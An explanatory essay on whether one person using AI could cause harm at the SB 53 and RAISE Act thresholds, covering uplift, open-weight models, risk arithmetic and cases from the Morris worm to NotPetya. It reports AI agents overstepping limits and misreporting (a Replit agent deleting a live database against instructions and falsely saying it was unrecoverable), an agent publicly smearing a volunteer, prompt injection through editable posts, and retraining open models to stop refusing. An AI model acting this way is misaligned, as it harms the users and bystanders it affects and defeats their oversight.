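# Could one person with AI cause large-scale harm? Lone actors compared with organisations and states

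## What counts as large-scale harm, and what one person would need

Lone-actor misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the harmful use of AI by one person without the staff, money or direction of an organisation. Most such misuse is small in scale, such as forging a document or stealing a password. People disagree more about whether one person with some technical education could use AI to kill dozens of people or cause billions of dollars in damage, on purpose or by accident, and about how that danger compares with the danger from organised groups and states.

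The AI systems concerned are general-purpose models, like those behind chatbots, that answer scientific questions, write computer programs and increasingly run those programs themselves. The two most discussed routes to mass harm are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and attacks on computer systems. Much of the disagreement is about how far a weapon or an attack depends on things a model cannot supply, and how many people would want to cause such harm.

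### The legal thresholds

Two American states have put numbers on the most serious harms from AI. California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, and the statute identifies them as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same figures. New York's legislators replaced the 2025 text in 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a notice from the law firm Wiley. The numbers are a political choice. An earlier draft of SB 53, analysed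 by a California Assembly committee, put the human toll at more than 100. Here, *large-scale harm* means harm at about the level the two states settled on, which is dozens of deaths or around a billion dollars of damage from one incident.

Both statutes count harm at these levels only if it involves particular conduct by the model. The model must have given expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted "with no meaningful human oversight" in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. If a lone hacker steered a model by hand through an attack costing $2 billion, twice the dollar threshold, the attack would arguably fall outside the definition because a human was overseeing the model. The legal figures are therefore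 useful for judging the scale of harm, but the full definition is less useful for identifying who might cause it.

Fraud and propaganda can hurt a great many people without crossing these thresholds. If a swindler used AI to take $2,000 from each of a million victims, the total would be $2 billion, but each theft is plausibly a separate incident. (Theft by false pretense is on the statutory list, so one autonomous scam that took a billion dollars at once could qualify.) Propaganda is not on the list, and it works through the separate decisions of many readers, so nobody can easily trace fifty deaths back to one event. A false rumour that cut a company's share value by $10 billion would not count either, since both laws exclude lost equity value from property damage. These harms may well add up to more than a single disaster would, but they accumulate over many incidents, and the evidence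 on whether one person could cause a catastrophe in a single event has little bearing on them.

### Malice and carelessness

California's legislators named both "malicious uses and malfunctions" as sources of catastrophic risk, and one person could be behind either. A malicious person chooses a target and tries again after a failure. A careless person causes harm unintentionally, like a student who lets an experimental program loose or an employee who gives an AI system too many permissions and leaves it unattended. Accidents need no motive, so any user of AI could cause one. But a careless person doesn't choose a target or keep trying to cause harm, so an accident is likely to become very large only if something multiplies the first mistake.

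Self-replication is the obvious way to multiply the harm one person can do. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, a 2000 essay for the magazine *Wired*, Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, observed that a bomb goes off once, whereas a thing that copies itself can quickly get out of control. In computing, such a thing is called a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help.

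Expertise only partly protects against accidents. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. The physicists had calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the actual yield was 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction. A state weapons programme failed to catch this error, and a person working alone would have no colleagues to check their work.

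### What one person would need

A deliberate attack on this scale requires knowledge, practical skill, money, time, materials and, if AI is to help, access to a capable model. Knowledge here means facts and methods that people can write down. Practical skill is harder to acquire because much of it is *tacit knowledge*, which people learn by doing and can hardly pass on in writing. A cook, for example, knows by the feel of the dough when to stop kneading, and laboratory work requires many similar judgements. Scholars of biological weapons have identified a lack of tacit knowledge as a major limit on weapons programmes, including those with large budgets. A *novice*, someone with a general technical education but no training in the relevant field, lacks both the specialist knowledge and the practical skill.

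Of everything on the list, materials differ most between biology and hacking. An attack on computers may need only a laptop and some rented servers. A biological attack requires a laboratory of some kind and an organism or the means to make one. Some companies that make DNA to order check what customers are ordering and who they are, a practice called *DNA synthesis screening*.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, grades attackers separately on technical skill with AI, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The money scale runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and the time scale from less than a day to more than six months. A lone actor is always at the lowest level of organisation, where one person or a group of up to four does every job. The highest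 level is for institutions of a hundred or more people, which retain knowledge when individual members leave. On the other five scales, a lone actor could be almost anywhere. For example, a government scientist with access to a restricted laboratory and a teenager working from a bedroom could both be lone actors, but the scientist would be far better equipped.

### Uplift, agents and open weights

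*Uplift* is how much more a person can achieve with an AI model than with the tools already available, such as a search engine. Researchers measure it by giving one group of people a model and a similar group only the internet, and comparing the results. In a trial from March 2026 that Zhang describes, novices with several frontier models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with internet search alone. This result does not show what the same novices could do in a laboratory.

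An uplift figure depends on the baseline and on whether the figure is relative or absolute. SB 53 sets its own baseline, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. *Relative uplift* is the gain compared with what the actor could do before, and *absolute uplift* is the total harm added. If a model raised a novice's chance of success from 0.01% to 1%, the relative uplift would be a hundredfold. If it raised an expert team's chance from 20% to 40%, the relative uplift would be only twofold, but the team's chance would rise by 20 percentage points, compared with about one for the novice. Which change adds more harm depends on how many novices and expert teams there are and how much damage each would do.

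An *AI agent* is a model that carries out a task over many steps by using software tools, with little human direction. A lone actor's typical weakness is the lack of a staff. Someone who can leave several agents working overnight gains a little of the division of labour that used to require an organisation, at least for work done on a computer.

Access to a model depends on how its maker releases it. Most frontier developers keep their models closed, running them on their own servers with *safeguards*, which are measures against misuse such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download. Users can run it on their own machines, which makes misuse harder to monitor, according to NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency. They can also switch off its filters or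 retrain it to stop refusing, and the developer can never recall it. Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. If that holds, safeguards on a closed model delay unrestricted access to a capability more than they prevent it, and the benefit of the delay depends on what defenders do in that time.

### Ability and motive

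Few people have ever been able to cause mass death on their own, and those few have seldom wanted to. In 2000, Joy feared that new technologies would give more people the ability. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, and chemical and biological programmes had tended to be large undertakings. Joy expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to need neither big facilities nor rare materials, so that knowledge alone would be enough. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He had in mind people like Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician whose home-made bombs killed three people over 17 years, and remarked that the world was lucky Kaczynski was not a molecular biologist.

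Dario Amodei builds on Joy's essay in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Amodei heads Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He assumes that mass destruction takes both motive and ability, and suggests that the two may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined character, a promising career and a lot to lose. Such a person rarely wants to kill large numbers of strangers. Someone who does is more often a "disturbed loner", who can carry out a school shooting but lacks the skill for anything larger. Amodei fears that a sufficiently good model would give the loner a virologist's ability. He expects it to do this more by guiding the loner patiently over weeks or months, as technical support helps a customer fix a computer, than by supplying any single dangerous fact. He reports that by mid-2025, Anthropic's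 measurements suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

Amodei names Kaczynski, the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins and the cult Aum Shinrikyo as exceptions to the pattern. Evidence that many terrorists are relatively well educated also seems to count against a negative correlation between ability and motive. Amodei answers that if attacks are difficult, those who succeed must be able people, whatever the relation between ability and motive in the general population. This reply is sound, but it also means that the record of successful attacks cannot confirm the correlation. The same record would appear if the wish for mass death were equally rare among the skilled and the unskilled. In that case, giving skill to everyone would still add attackers, though fewer than Amodei fears.

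Amodei says the best objection to his view, which he has rarely seen anyone raise, is that a model may be useful for an attack in principle without any attacker choosing to use it. A biological weapon may infect the person who makes it, does not suit the military-style fantasies of many violent people, and is hard to aim at anyone in particular. The work would take months even with good guidance, and most disturbed individuals may not have the patience. The kinds of violence people choose also seem to depend little on technology. Amodei notes that serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and then gave way to mass shootings, with no technical change to explain the shift; killers appear to have copied one another.

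He replies that all this is "very flimsy protection". Motives can change for any reason or none, and some terrorists are patient; he cites the hijackers of 11 September 2001. Even an extremely rare motive needs to appear only once. He says he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes possible, but he argues that the risk becomes serious when added up over millions of people and several years.

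The hijackers are a weak example of what a lone actor could do, since an organisation recruited, paid and directed them, and their patience may have come partly from belonging to it. The objection that a lone actor would lack patience is much weaker for hacking than for biology. Agents can do the tedious part of a computer intrusion, and the usual motive, money, is far more common than a wish for mass death. Amodei considers cyberattacks much less likely than biological attacks to kill people, but a lone person who wants a large ransom might still cause a billion dollars of damage, and so meet the financial half of the legal threshold, without any of the psychology that the argument about plagues requires.

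### Cheap destruction in a large population

Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion without a theory of what attackers are like. He imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear fission explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He thinks cities would not survive this for long. Any randomly chosen person has a small chance of having a motive to use such a device, such as ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity, so in a population of billions some people would have one. Bostrom calls those who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves "the apocalyptic residual".

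He also weighs how easy a weapon is to make against how destructive it is. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build a nuclear device, most cities would probably escape. If the same team could spend that year making a germ that could kill billions from a single release, one success anywhere would be enough to cause that harm. The world is therefore in danger if people can cause moderate harm extremely easily, or extreme harm with moderate ease.

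Bostrom's conclusion concerns a much larger disaster than those the American statutes cover. By the devastation of civilisation he means at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether any technology that dangerous will appear, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that none will, and he discusses far-reaching surveillance as a remedy. For harm on the scale of fifty deaths, the same reasoning requires only a tool that is cheap and moderately destructive. The result depends on how small the "some small chance" is. If one person in a million would use the tool, a world of eight billion contains 8,000 such people, but if only one in a hundred billion would, it probably contains none. The law of large numbers does not show which figure is right, and Bostrom does not claim to know.

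### An illustrative calculation

The arguments of Amodei and Bostrom fit into one line of arithmetic:

Expected successes per year = population × share with the motive × share of those who are able × chance of success.

The following figures are purely illustrative. Suppose 1 billion people have access to a capable model and one in a million has the motive to mount an attack in a given year. That gives 1,000 people. If 0.01% of them are able to mount one, the expected number of able attackers is 0.1. If each has a 10% chance of success, the expected number of successes is 0.01, a yearly risk of about 1%. If AI raises the able share to 1% and nothing else changes, the expected number of successes rises to 1 per year.

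If the expected number of successful attacks is 1 a year, some years would have two or three and others none. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a given year is 1 − e^(−expected successes), or about 63%.

| Share of the motivated who are able | Expected successes per year | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
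| 0.01% | 0.01 | about 1% | about 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | about 10% | about 63% |
| 1% | 1 | about 63% | over 99.9% |

The able share is the share among people with the motive, so it depends on Amodei's correlation. If skilled people seldom have the motive, this share starts out lower than in the general population, and a tool that teaches everyone has more room to raise it.

Of the four inputs, only the population is known even roughly. Nobody knows what share of people have the motive, and those who do tend to conceal it until they act. If that share is one in a hundred million instead of one in a million, the yearly risk in the bottom row falls from 63% back to 1%, which cancels the entire effect of AI in the example. The chance of success is almost as uncertain, because there have been few serious attempts to learn from. Tests of AI models provide some evidence about the share of people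 with the ability, though mostly through written questions and simulated tasks.

The formula also assumes that attackers act independently, whereas Amodei and Bostrom both expect them to imitate one another, so a first success could raise the share of people with the motive. It assumes that defences stay fixed, although governments and companies would surely respond to a first attack. It counts every success equally, whether fifty people die or a million. It omits careless people, and it omits groups, in which one member can supply the motive and another the skill.

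### Which one person?

To test how much a model adds to a person's ability, a developer has to decide what kind of person to consider. Readers can look for that decision in the company's *safety framework*, a published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Zhang extracted every description of an attacker related to hacking or to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the frameworks of the twelve frontier developers that had published one by 21 April 2026.

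The companies' descriptions of attackers have little in common. For weapons, Amazon's policy refers to a person who is not a subject-matter expert, OpenAI's to novices with a basic relevant technical background, and Google DeepMind's to "low to medium resourced actors". Anthropic's mentions individuals and small teams with basic technical backgrounds, as well as better-resourced expert teams, but describes no attacker for hacking. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe none in either field. The most exact profile comes from Magic, a small developer, whose policy describes a malicious person with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months, and $1 million to spend on computing. The other policies do not make clear what separates a low-skilled attacker from a medium-skilled one, or what "well-resourced" means. Two companies can therefore report that a model gives little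 help to novices but mean different people by "novices". Zhang adds that major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek, have mostly published no such descriptions, although they cannot correct a misjudgement after release.

A more careful scale comes from RAND, an American research institute, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND's researchers wanted to know who might steal a model from its developer, and sorted operations into five tiers by the resources behind them:

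1. attempts by amateurs;
2. efforts by a professional who takes an opportunity;
3. criminal hacking gangs, and insiders who turn on their employer;
4. the routine work of institutions with a leading capacity for hacking, such as state agencies;
5. the few operations that the very best of those institutions put first.

Each tier includes the capacities of those below it. The second covers one person proficient in information security who has a few weeks, a budget of up to $10,000 and personal equipment. RAND's researchers call the single scale a simplification. For example, the third tier groups disgruntled employees with terrorists and criminal hackers. They also caution that their scores describe one operation at a time. If many people at a given tier are likely to try, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher. Bostrom's point about large populations applies here on a smaller scale.

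One person can therefore belong in any of the three lowest tiers, as an amateur in the first, a skilled outsider in the second or an insider with privileged access in the third. Magic's hypothetical undergraduate is also one person, but has a hundred times the budget of RAND's skilled outsider. Tiers based on money, time and training also don't show what a person can do after handing part of the work to AI agents.

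## One careless person: the Morris worm and AI agents left to run

The best-known computer accident caused by one person is the Morris worm of November 1988. Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell University, wrote a program meant to copy itself from machine to machine, use little computing time and avoid notice. According to the appeal court's opinion in *United States v. Morris* (2d Cir. 1991), he wanted to show how poor security was on the Internet, then a research network of about 60,000 computers. He did not program the worm to delete or alter anyone's data.

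### How the worm overloaded its hosts

The worm could get into a new machine in four ways. Two used flaws in common programs, one for delivering mail and one for looking up other users. The third used lists of trusted computers, which let people move between machines without a password. The fourth was to guess passwords. Morris released the worm from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to hide its origin at Cornell. It was on machines at Stanford by nine that evening and had reached thousands of computers by early the next morning.

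Morris had foreseen that several copies of the worm on one machine would slow the machine down and expose the worm. Each arriving copy therefore checked whether the machine already had one, and normally quit if it did. But a programmer could have protected a machine by making it always report that it had a copy. To get round this defence, Morris programmed the worm to ignore such reports one time in seven.

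This ratio would have done little harm if copies had arrived rarely. Morris also expected machines to be shut down every week or two, which would have removed any extra copies. But he badly underestimated how often the worm would return to the same machine. *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, a retrospective by Spafford, a Purdue University computer scientist who had analysed the worm in 1988, reports that one machine at the University of Chicago logged over 225 attempts from Cornell between midnight and 7:30 a.m. If a vulnerable machine had received that many attempts and all had succeeded, about 32 copies (225 ÷ 7) would have ignored the check and stayed. At the University of Utah, the load on one machine, normally below 10, reached 100 within about an hour.

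*With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), an analysis by two members of the MIT team that took the program apart, found that, besides the error in the ratio, the check itself often failed. If several copies arrived within seconds of one another, some missed the check and could no longer be stopped by it. A copy set to quit first spent time collecting targets and guessing passwords. Overloaded machines were also slow to answer, so more copies stopped waiting for a reply and kept running. Each extra copy then looked for new machines to infect, which made the overload worse.

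When Morris saw what was happening, he phoned a friend at Harvard, who at 3:34 a.m. posted an anonymous warning with instructions for stopping the worm. The message sat for about 20 hours at a mail relay that was off the network for most of the crisis. Many sites had also shut down their mail to keep the worm out, so they could not receive the instructions by email. Morris had built no way to halt the worm remotely, and by then he could do little more than the people whose machines it was overloading.

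### The uncertain toll

The worm is usually said to have infected 6,000 computers, a tenth of the Internet. That figure began when MIT staff told a television crew that the Internet had 60,000 machines and that perhaps 10% of MIT's own 2,000 were infected. Some journalists then applied the percentage to the whole network. Eichin and Rochlis called the 10% "a pure guess". GAO, Congress's audit office, pointed out in *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) that other sites did not have the same share of vulnerable machines as MIT. A Harvard researcher who had asked users around the network estimated that between 1,000 and 3,000 computers were infected.

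The cost is even less certain. The same researcher estimated it at between $100,000 and $10 million. Two large government laboratories put their own losses at $72,500 and $100,000, mostly in staff time. *Viruses* (Zalud, 1989), an article in a security trade magazine, gave a figure of $96 million for 6,200 computers, or more than $15,000 a machine, which seems hard to reconcile with the laboratories' losses. Even the highest figure is less than a tenth of the billion dollars in the American statutes, and the worm killed nobody.

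A jury convicted Morris in January 1990 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal he argued that prosecutors had to prove he meant to cause a loss, but the Second Circuit held that they only had to prove he meant to enter the computers without permission. The damage was apparently an accident, but Morris has never explained himself publicly, and Spafford warns against assuming that his purpose was harmless. Spafford does think the code shows that Morris planned no immediate destruction, since someone of his ability could easily have added destructive features.

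The worm also changed how people respond to such incidents. In 1988 nobody was in charge of security across the Internet. University programmers who knew one another did most of the repair work and cleared the worm from most sites in about two days. After a separate break-in to a military network later that month, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set up the first Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to later emergencies.

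Two things limited the damage. The worm ran only on two makes of computer using versions of one operating system, Berkeley Unix, so most of the network was immune. It also carried no destructive code, though experts told GAO that a slightly enhanced version could have erased files, or altered them unnoticed for weeks. Spafford wrote in 2003 that the first protection had already weakened, because far more of the world's computers ran the same software.

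### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike caused a much larger accident without a self-copying program. Its Falcon software watches for attacks on customers' computers. Falcon works deep inside the operating system and starts early so that it can catch malicious programs before they run. CrowdStrike regularly sends it new descriptions of suspicious behaviour over the Internet.

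According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one type of description had 21 fields to compare, but Falcon supplied only 20 values. The company's tests missed this because they allowed the last field to match anything, so Falcon never looked for the missing value. The update of 19 July was the first to require a specific match there, so Falcon tried to read a 21st value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

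CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to the times in Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update had affected about 8.5 million machines by then. That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. Fortune (2024) reported that CrowdStrike had almost 24,000 business customers, including nearly 60% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Airlines grounded planes and businesses closed for the day.

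The insurance firm Parametrix published the most cited loss estimate, *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), which puts the direct loss to Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft at $5.4 billion. Healthcare companies lost $1.9 billion and six airlines about $860 million. The estimate appeared five days after the outage and depends on the firm's own model, but it leaves out public bodies and all businesses outside the Fortune 500. Even if it were several times too high, one faulty file would still have caused more than a billion dollars in losses.

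### Reach, skill and intent

The *reach* of a piece of code is the number of systems that will accept and run it. Reach explains most of the difference between these two accidents. Dividing the $5.4 billion by 8.5 million machines gives about $635 a machine, and the true figure is higher because the estimate omits most of the victims. By the Harvard researcher's figures, the Morris worm cost anywhere from about $33 to $10,000 a machine. The harm to each computer may therefore have been similar. But CrowdStrike's update crashed at least 1,400 times as many machines as the worm infected, and many of the machines it crashed were more important to daily life.

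Skill explains much less. Morris needed considerable skill to get strangers' computers to run his program. CrowdStrike's customers had installed Falcon themselves and had agreed to receive its updates, so the faulty file needed no skill to get in. Nor does intent explain the difference, since neither Morris nor CrowdStrike wanted to crash anything. (NotPetya, a deliberate attack that also travelled through a trusted software update, belongs to the next section.)

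But intent still matters once someone has reach. An attacker with the same update channel could have destroyed data instead of crashing machines that technicians could repair. Reach limits the damage a person can do, and a malicious person will usually get closer to that limit than a careless one. Reach is also expensive to acquire. CrowdStrike had built a large business to gain access to those 8.5 million machines, and few individuals have anything comparable. A careless person could have such reach as an employee who can publish updates, as the maintainer of a widely used program, or, like Morris, as the author of a program that copies itself.

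Most of CrowdStrike's remedies were code fixes and extra checks and tests, but two limited how many machines a mistake could affect. The company began sending such updates to a small group of machines first and to wider groups only if nothing went wrong, and it gave customers more control over when and where to install them. With a staged release, the same mistake might have crashed thousands of machines instead of millions.

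### A deleted database

AI agents give ordinary users new ways to make mistakes, though the best-documented accidents so far have had little reach. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an application with Replit's AI agent. He described what he wanted in plain English, and the agent wrote and ran the code. By Lemkin's account, about nine days into the project the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. He had told it to make no further changes without permission.

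The agent then said that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

Lemkin was the direct victim, and the damage did not spread beyond one project. The agent had access only to what he had given it, and a working copy of the data survived. Neither protection is guaranteed, since another agent might hold an administrator's password for a service with thousands of customers, or be able to delete the backups along with the data. Lemkin's written instruction gave no real protection, because nothing in the system enforced it.

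### Moltbook and OpenClaw

Software written by AI can also expose people who never used the AI. In January 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and reply to one another. Schlicht said he had left all of the coding to AI. Within days, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone who knew where to look could read and change the site's whole database. It contained private messages between agents, about 35,000 email addresses and about 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords for the agents' accounts.

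Wiz told Schlicht, and the hole was closed within hours. The known harm was that a stranger could have taken over any account on the site. The damage stayed small partly because the site was only days old and well-meaning researchers reported the flaw. Wiz counted only about 17,000 human owners behind the 1.5 million agents.

The ability to edit posts was potentially more serious than the leak. Agents on Moltbook read others' posts, and an agent may mistake text it reads for an instruction, so someone who could edit every post could have tried to steer thousands of agents at once. The harm would have depended on what those agents could do outside Moltbook.

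Many of them ran on OpenClaw, a free program by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger that lets a model act on its user's computer, often with access to email, files and messaging accounts. In early 2026 security researchers found tens of thousands of OpenClaw installations that anyone on the Internet could contact, generally because their owners had set them up carelessly. These exposed installations had not necessarily been broken into, and each owner's mistake endangered mainly that owner. But a flaw in the shared program would affect all of them at once, much as a flaw in Falcon affected CrowdStrike's customers. Differences between private set-ups offer some protection, which would shrink if most people used the same agent with the same default settings.

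### An attack on a volunteer

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a free library that programmers use to draw charts. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, had submitted a change to the library's code. Shambaugh rejected it because the project wanted a human to answer for each contribution. The agent then looked into his history and wrote the post, which accused him of prejudice and of guarding his own position. A person who claimed to run the agent later said anonymously that nobody had told it to write the post and that it had been working with little supervision.

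That statement can't be checked, so the case is weaker evidence of an accident than Lemkin's. If it is true, the owner was careless in giving an agent a public account and a forceful personality and then not watching it. The harm was to one man's reputation, and he responded publicly under his own name. Someone with less standing, or with hundreds of agents writing about them, would find it harder to respond.

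For large-scale harm, the rejected code matters more than the blog post. Shambaugh says programmers download Matplotlib more than 100 million times a month. There is no sign that the agent's change was harmful, but a faulty change to such a library could spread to a great many other programs, and often it is up to a few volunteers to catch it by reading each proposal. If agents send more proposals than the volunteers can read, or if the volunteers also use agents to do the reading, a careless stranger could gain some of the reach that CrowdStrike had.

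### Is carelessness the likelier route?

The case for carelessness begins with numbers, since accidents need no motive and millions of people use agents. The record also contains at least one accident that passed the billion-dollar mark. The calculation about attackers in the previous section has a simple counterpart for accidents:

Expected large accidents per year = people running agents × serious mistakes per person × share of mistakes that spread widely.

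Suppose, for illustration, that 100 million people run agents and one in a hundred makes a serious mistake each year, for a total of a million mistakes. If one in ten million such mistakes spreads widely before anyone stops it, the expected number of large accidents is 0.1 a year, or one a decade. If the share that spreads rises tenfold, the expected number rises to one a year, even though people are no more careless than before.

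The first two inputs suggest that carelessness is the greater danger, but the third counts against this. The harm done by Lemkin's agent, Schlicht's website and MJ Rathbun was limited in each case to one project, one service or one person. Hundreds of similar cases would show that small accidents are common, but we could learn little from them about how often one becomes a catastrophe. The billion-dollar accident came from an organisation with thousands of customers. Morris did act alone, but even the highest estimate of the damage he caused is far below a billion dollars.

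Someone who causes damage by accident will try to stop it, whereas an attacker will try to prevent the repair. Morris tried to stop his worm as soon as he understood what it was doing, and CrowdStrike withdrew its update in little more than an hour. An accident can therefore cause large-scale harm only if most of the harm happens quickly or cannot be undone.

Carelessness is therefore probably the more likely cause of any given incident with an AI agent, and it may also be the more likely cause of a very large financial loss. The evidence does not show that one careless person acting alone is likely to cause such a loss. The most plausible candidate is someone who can already reach many computers through an employer or a popular piece of software, and who lets an agent publish changes without a staged release. The argument is weaker still for mass death. Computer failures can endanger patients,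 and healthcare companies lost the most in the CrowdStrike outage, but Parametrix's estimate covers only financial losses.

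## Mirai and NotPetya: students and a military service before AI

Deliberate attackers had reached very large numbers of computers well before AI agents could help them. Some were students working alone or with friends, and others were officers of a military intelligence service. Their attacks give a baseline for what individuals could do with code alone and what a state could add.

### Three young men and a botnet

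Mirai was a program that took over cameras, video recorders, routers and other household devices. It joined them into a *botnet*, a network of hijacked machines that follow one controller's commands without their owners' knowledge. Mirai's operators used the botnet for denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines send a target so much traffic at once that it can't serve real visitors.

Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman created the Mirai botnet in the summer and autumn of 2016. They were 21, 20 and 21 when they pleaded guilty in December 2017, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases*. Jha had studied computer science at Rutgers University in New Jersey. The trade publication Dark Reading reported that he and White also ran a small company that sold protection from denial-of-service attacks.

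According to Jha's plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, the three wanted to attack business competitors and people they held grudges against, and to earn money by renting out the botnet. Many of their targets were servers for the video game Minecraft. The three hoped to force the servers' owners to buy protection from them, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), the news site of the journalist Brian Krebs.

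Mirai spread by looking for devices on the Internet and trying a short list of factory-set passwords, which most owners had never changed. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April et al., USENIX Security 2017) traced the start to a scan from a single address on 1 August 2016. The botnet had 11,000 devices within ten minutes and about 64,500 within 20 hours. In September it levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000.

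Krebs's own site was an early target. On 21 September the botnet sent it 623 gigabits of traffic a second, 35 times the average of earlier attacks on the site. The site stayed offline for nearly four days. The scale of an attack was evidently a poor guide to how large a group was behind it. Mirai was so powerful that experts feared it was the work of a state-sponsored organisation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ex-Rutgers student pleads to cyberattacks, creating IoT botnet that brought down Internet* (2017).

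### After the code was public

On 30 September 2016 Jha posted Mirai's source code on a criminal forum "to create plausible deniability", according to the plea agreement quoted in Kerner's *Mirai IoT Botnet Creators Plead Guilty for Roles in Cyber-Attacks*. If many people had the code, finding it on his computer would be weaker evidence against him.

Many people soon had Mirai's code. Antonakakis and colleagues identified 33 clusters of control servers that shared no infrastructure, which suggests many separate operators. Some of these operators began exploiting a flaw in home routers, and the number of infected devices briefly peaked at 600,000 at the end of November. That was at least twice the size of the botnet run by Mirai's three creators, so they were not solely responsible for the peak. By late February 2017 the total had fallen to about 100,000, probably in part because some network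 operators had cleaned up or blocked infected devices.

The best-known Mirai attack also came from people who had not written the original malware. On 21 October 2016 a flood of traffic hit Dyn, a company that helped browsers turn website names into numerical addresses. Twitter, Amazon, PayPal and Netflix were unreachable or only intermittently reachable for several hours. Antonakakis and colleagues traced the attack to a different Mirai cluster from the one its creators used. In 2020 a person who had been a juvenile at the time of the attack pleaded guilty to taking part, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Individual Pleads Guilty to Participating in Internet-of-Things Cyberattack in 2016*. This person and others had built a variant of Mirai and were trying to knock Sony's PlayStation Network offline. Dyn handled addresses for PlayStation, so the attack also disrupted Dyn's other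 customers. Sony estimated that it lost about $2.7 million in net revenue.

Jha's release of the code was an early case of uplift. A teenager who had not invented Mirai could use it to disrupt some of the largest websites in the world, and Jha could not recall it, just as a developer cannot recall an open-weight model. But the damage did not grow as fast as the number of attackers, because they competed for the same badly protected devices. Mirai shut down rival programs on the machines it entered, and operators used their botnets to attack one another's control servers.

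Mirai's code was still in use in 2025. Aisuru, a botnet built on it, reached 29.6 terabits a second that October, nearly fifty times the size of the attack that hit Krebs in 2016. Researchers at the Chinese security company XLab, citing unnamed sources, say that three people ran Aisuru. In March 2026 American, Canadian and German authorities acted against it and three other botnets, which together had hijacked more than three million devices. Yet victims reported modest losses. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) mentions tens of thousands of dollars for some victims. A denial-of-service attack blocks a service while the traffic lasts and usually leaves the data intact, so even a record attack may do little permanent harm.

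In September 2018 a federal judge in Alaska sentenced Mirai's creators to five years' probation and 2,500 hours of community service each, with no prison time, and ordered them to pay $127,000 in restitution. They had cooperated extensively with the FBI, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Hackers’ Cooperation with FBI Leads to Substantial Assistance*.

A month later a judge in New Jersey sentenced Jha to six months of home confinement and ordered him to pay $8.6 million for a separate series of attacks on Rutgers, which had begun in November 2014, long before Mirai. The $8.6 million was the university's own estimate of what the attacks had cost it (KrebsOnSecurity, 2018). Jha was the only defendant, so this case is the better measure of what one student did alone. The sum is less than a hundredth of the billion dollars in the American statutes.

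### A military unit

NotPetya appeared on 27 June 2017. The British and American governments blamed Russia for the attack in February 2018. In October 2020 an American grand jury indicted six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, for this attack and several others. The indictment accuses four of the six of developing parts of NotPetya, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020). No court has tested these charges.

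By the time of NotPetya, the unit had about 19 months' experience of attacking Ukrainian institutions. Prosecutors date its campaign from November 2015, and its earlier attacks had caused blackouts and hit the finance ministry and treasury.

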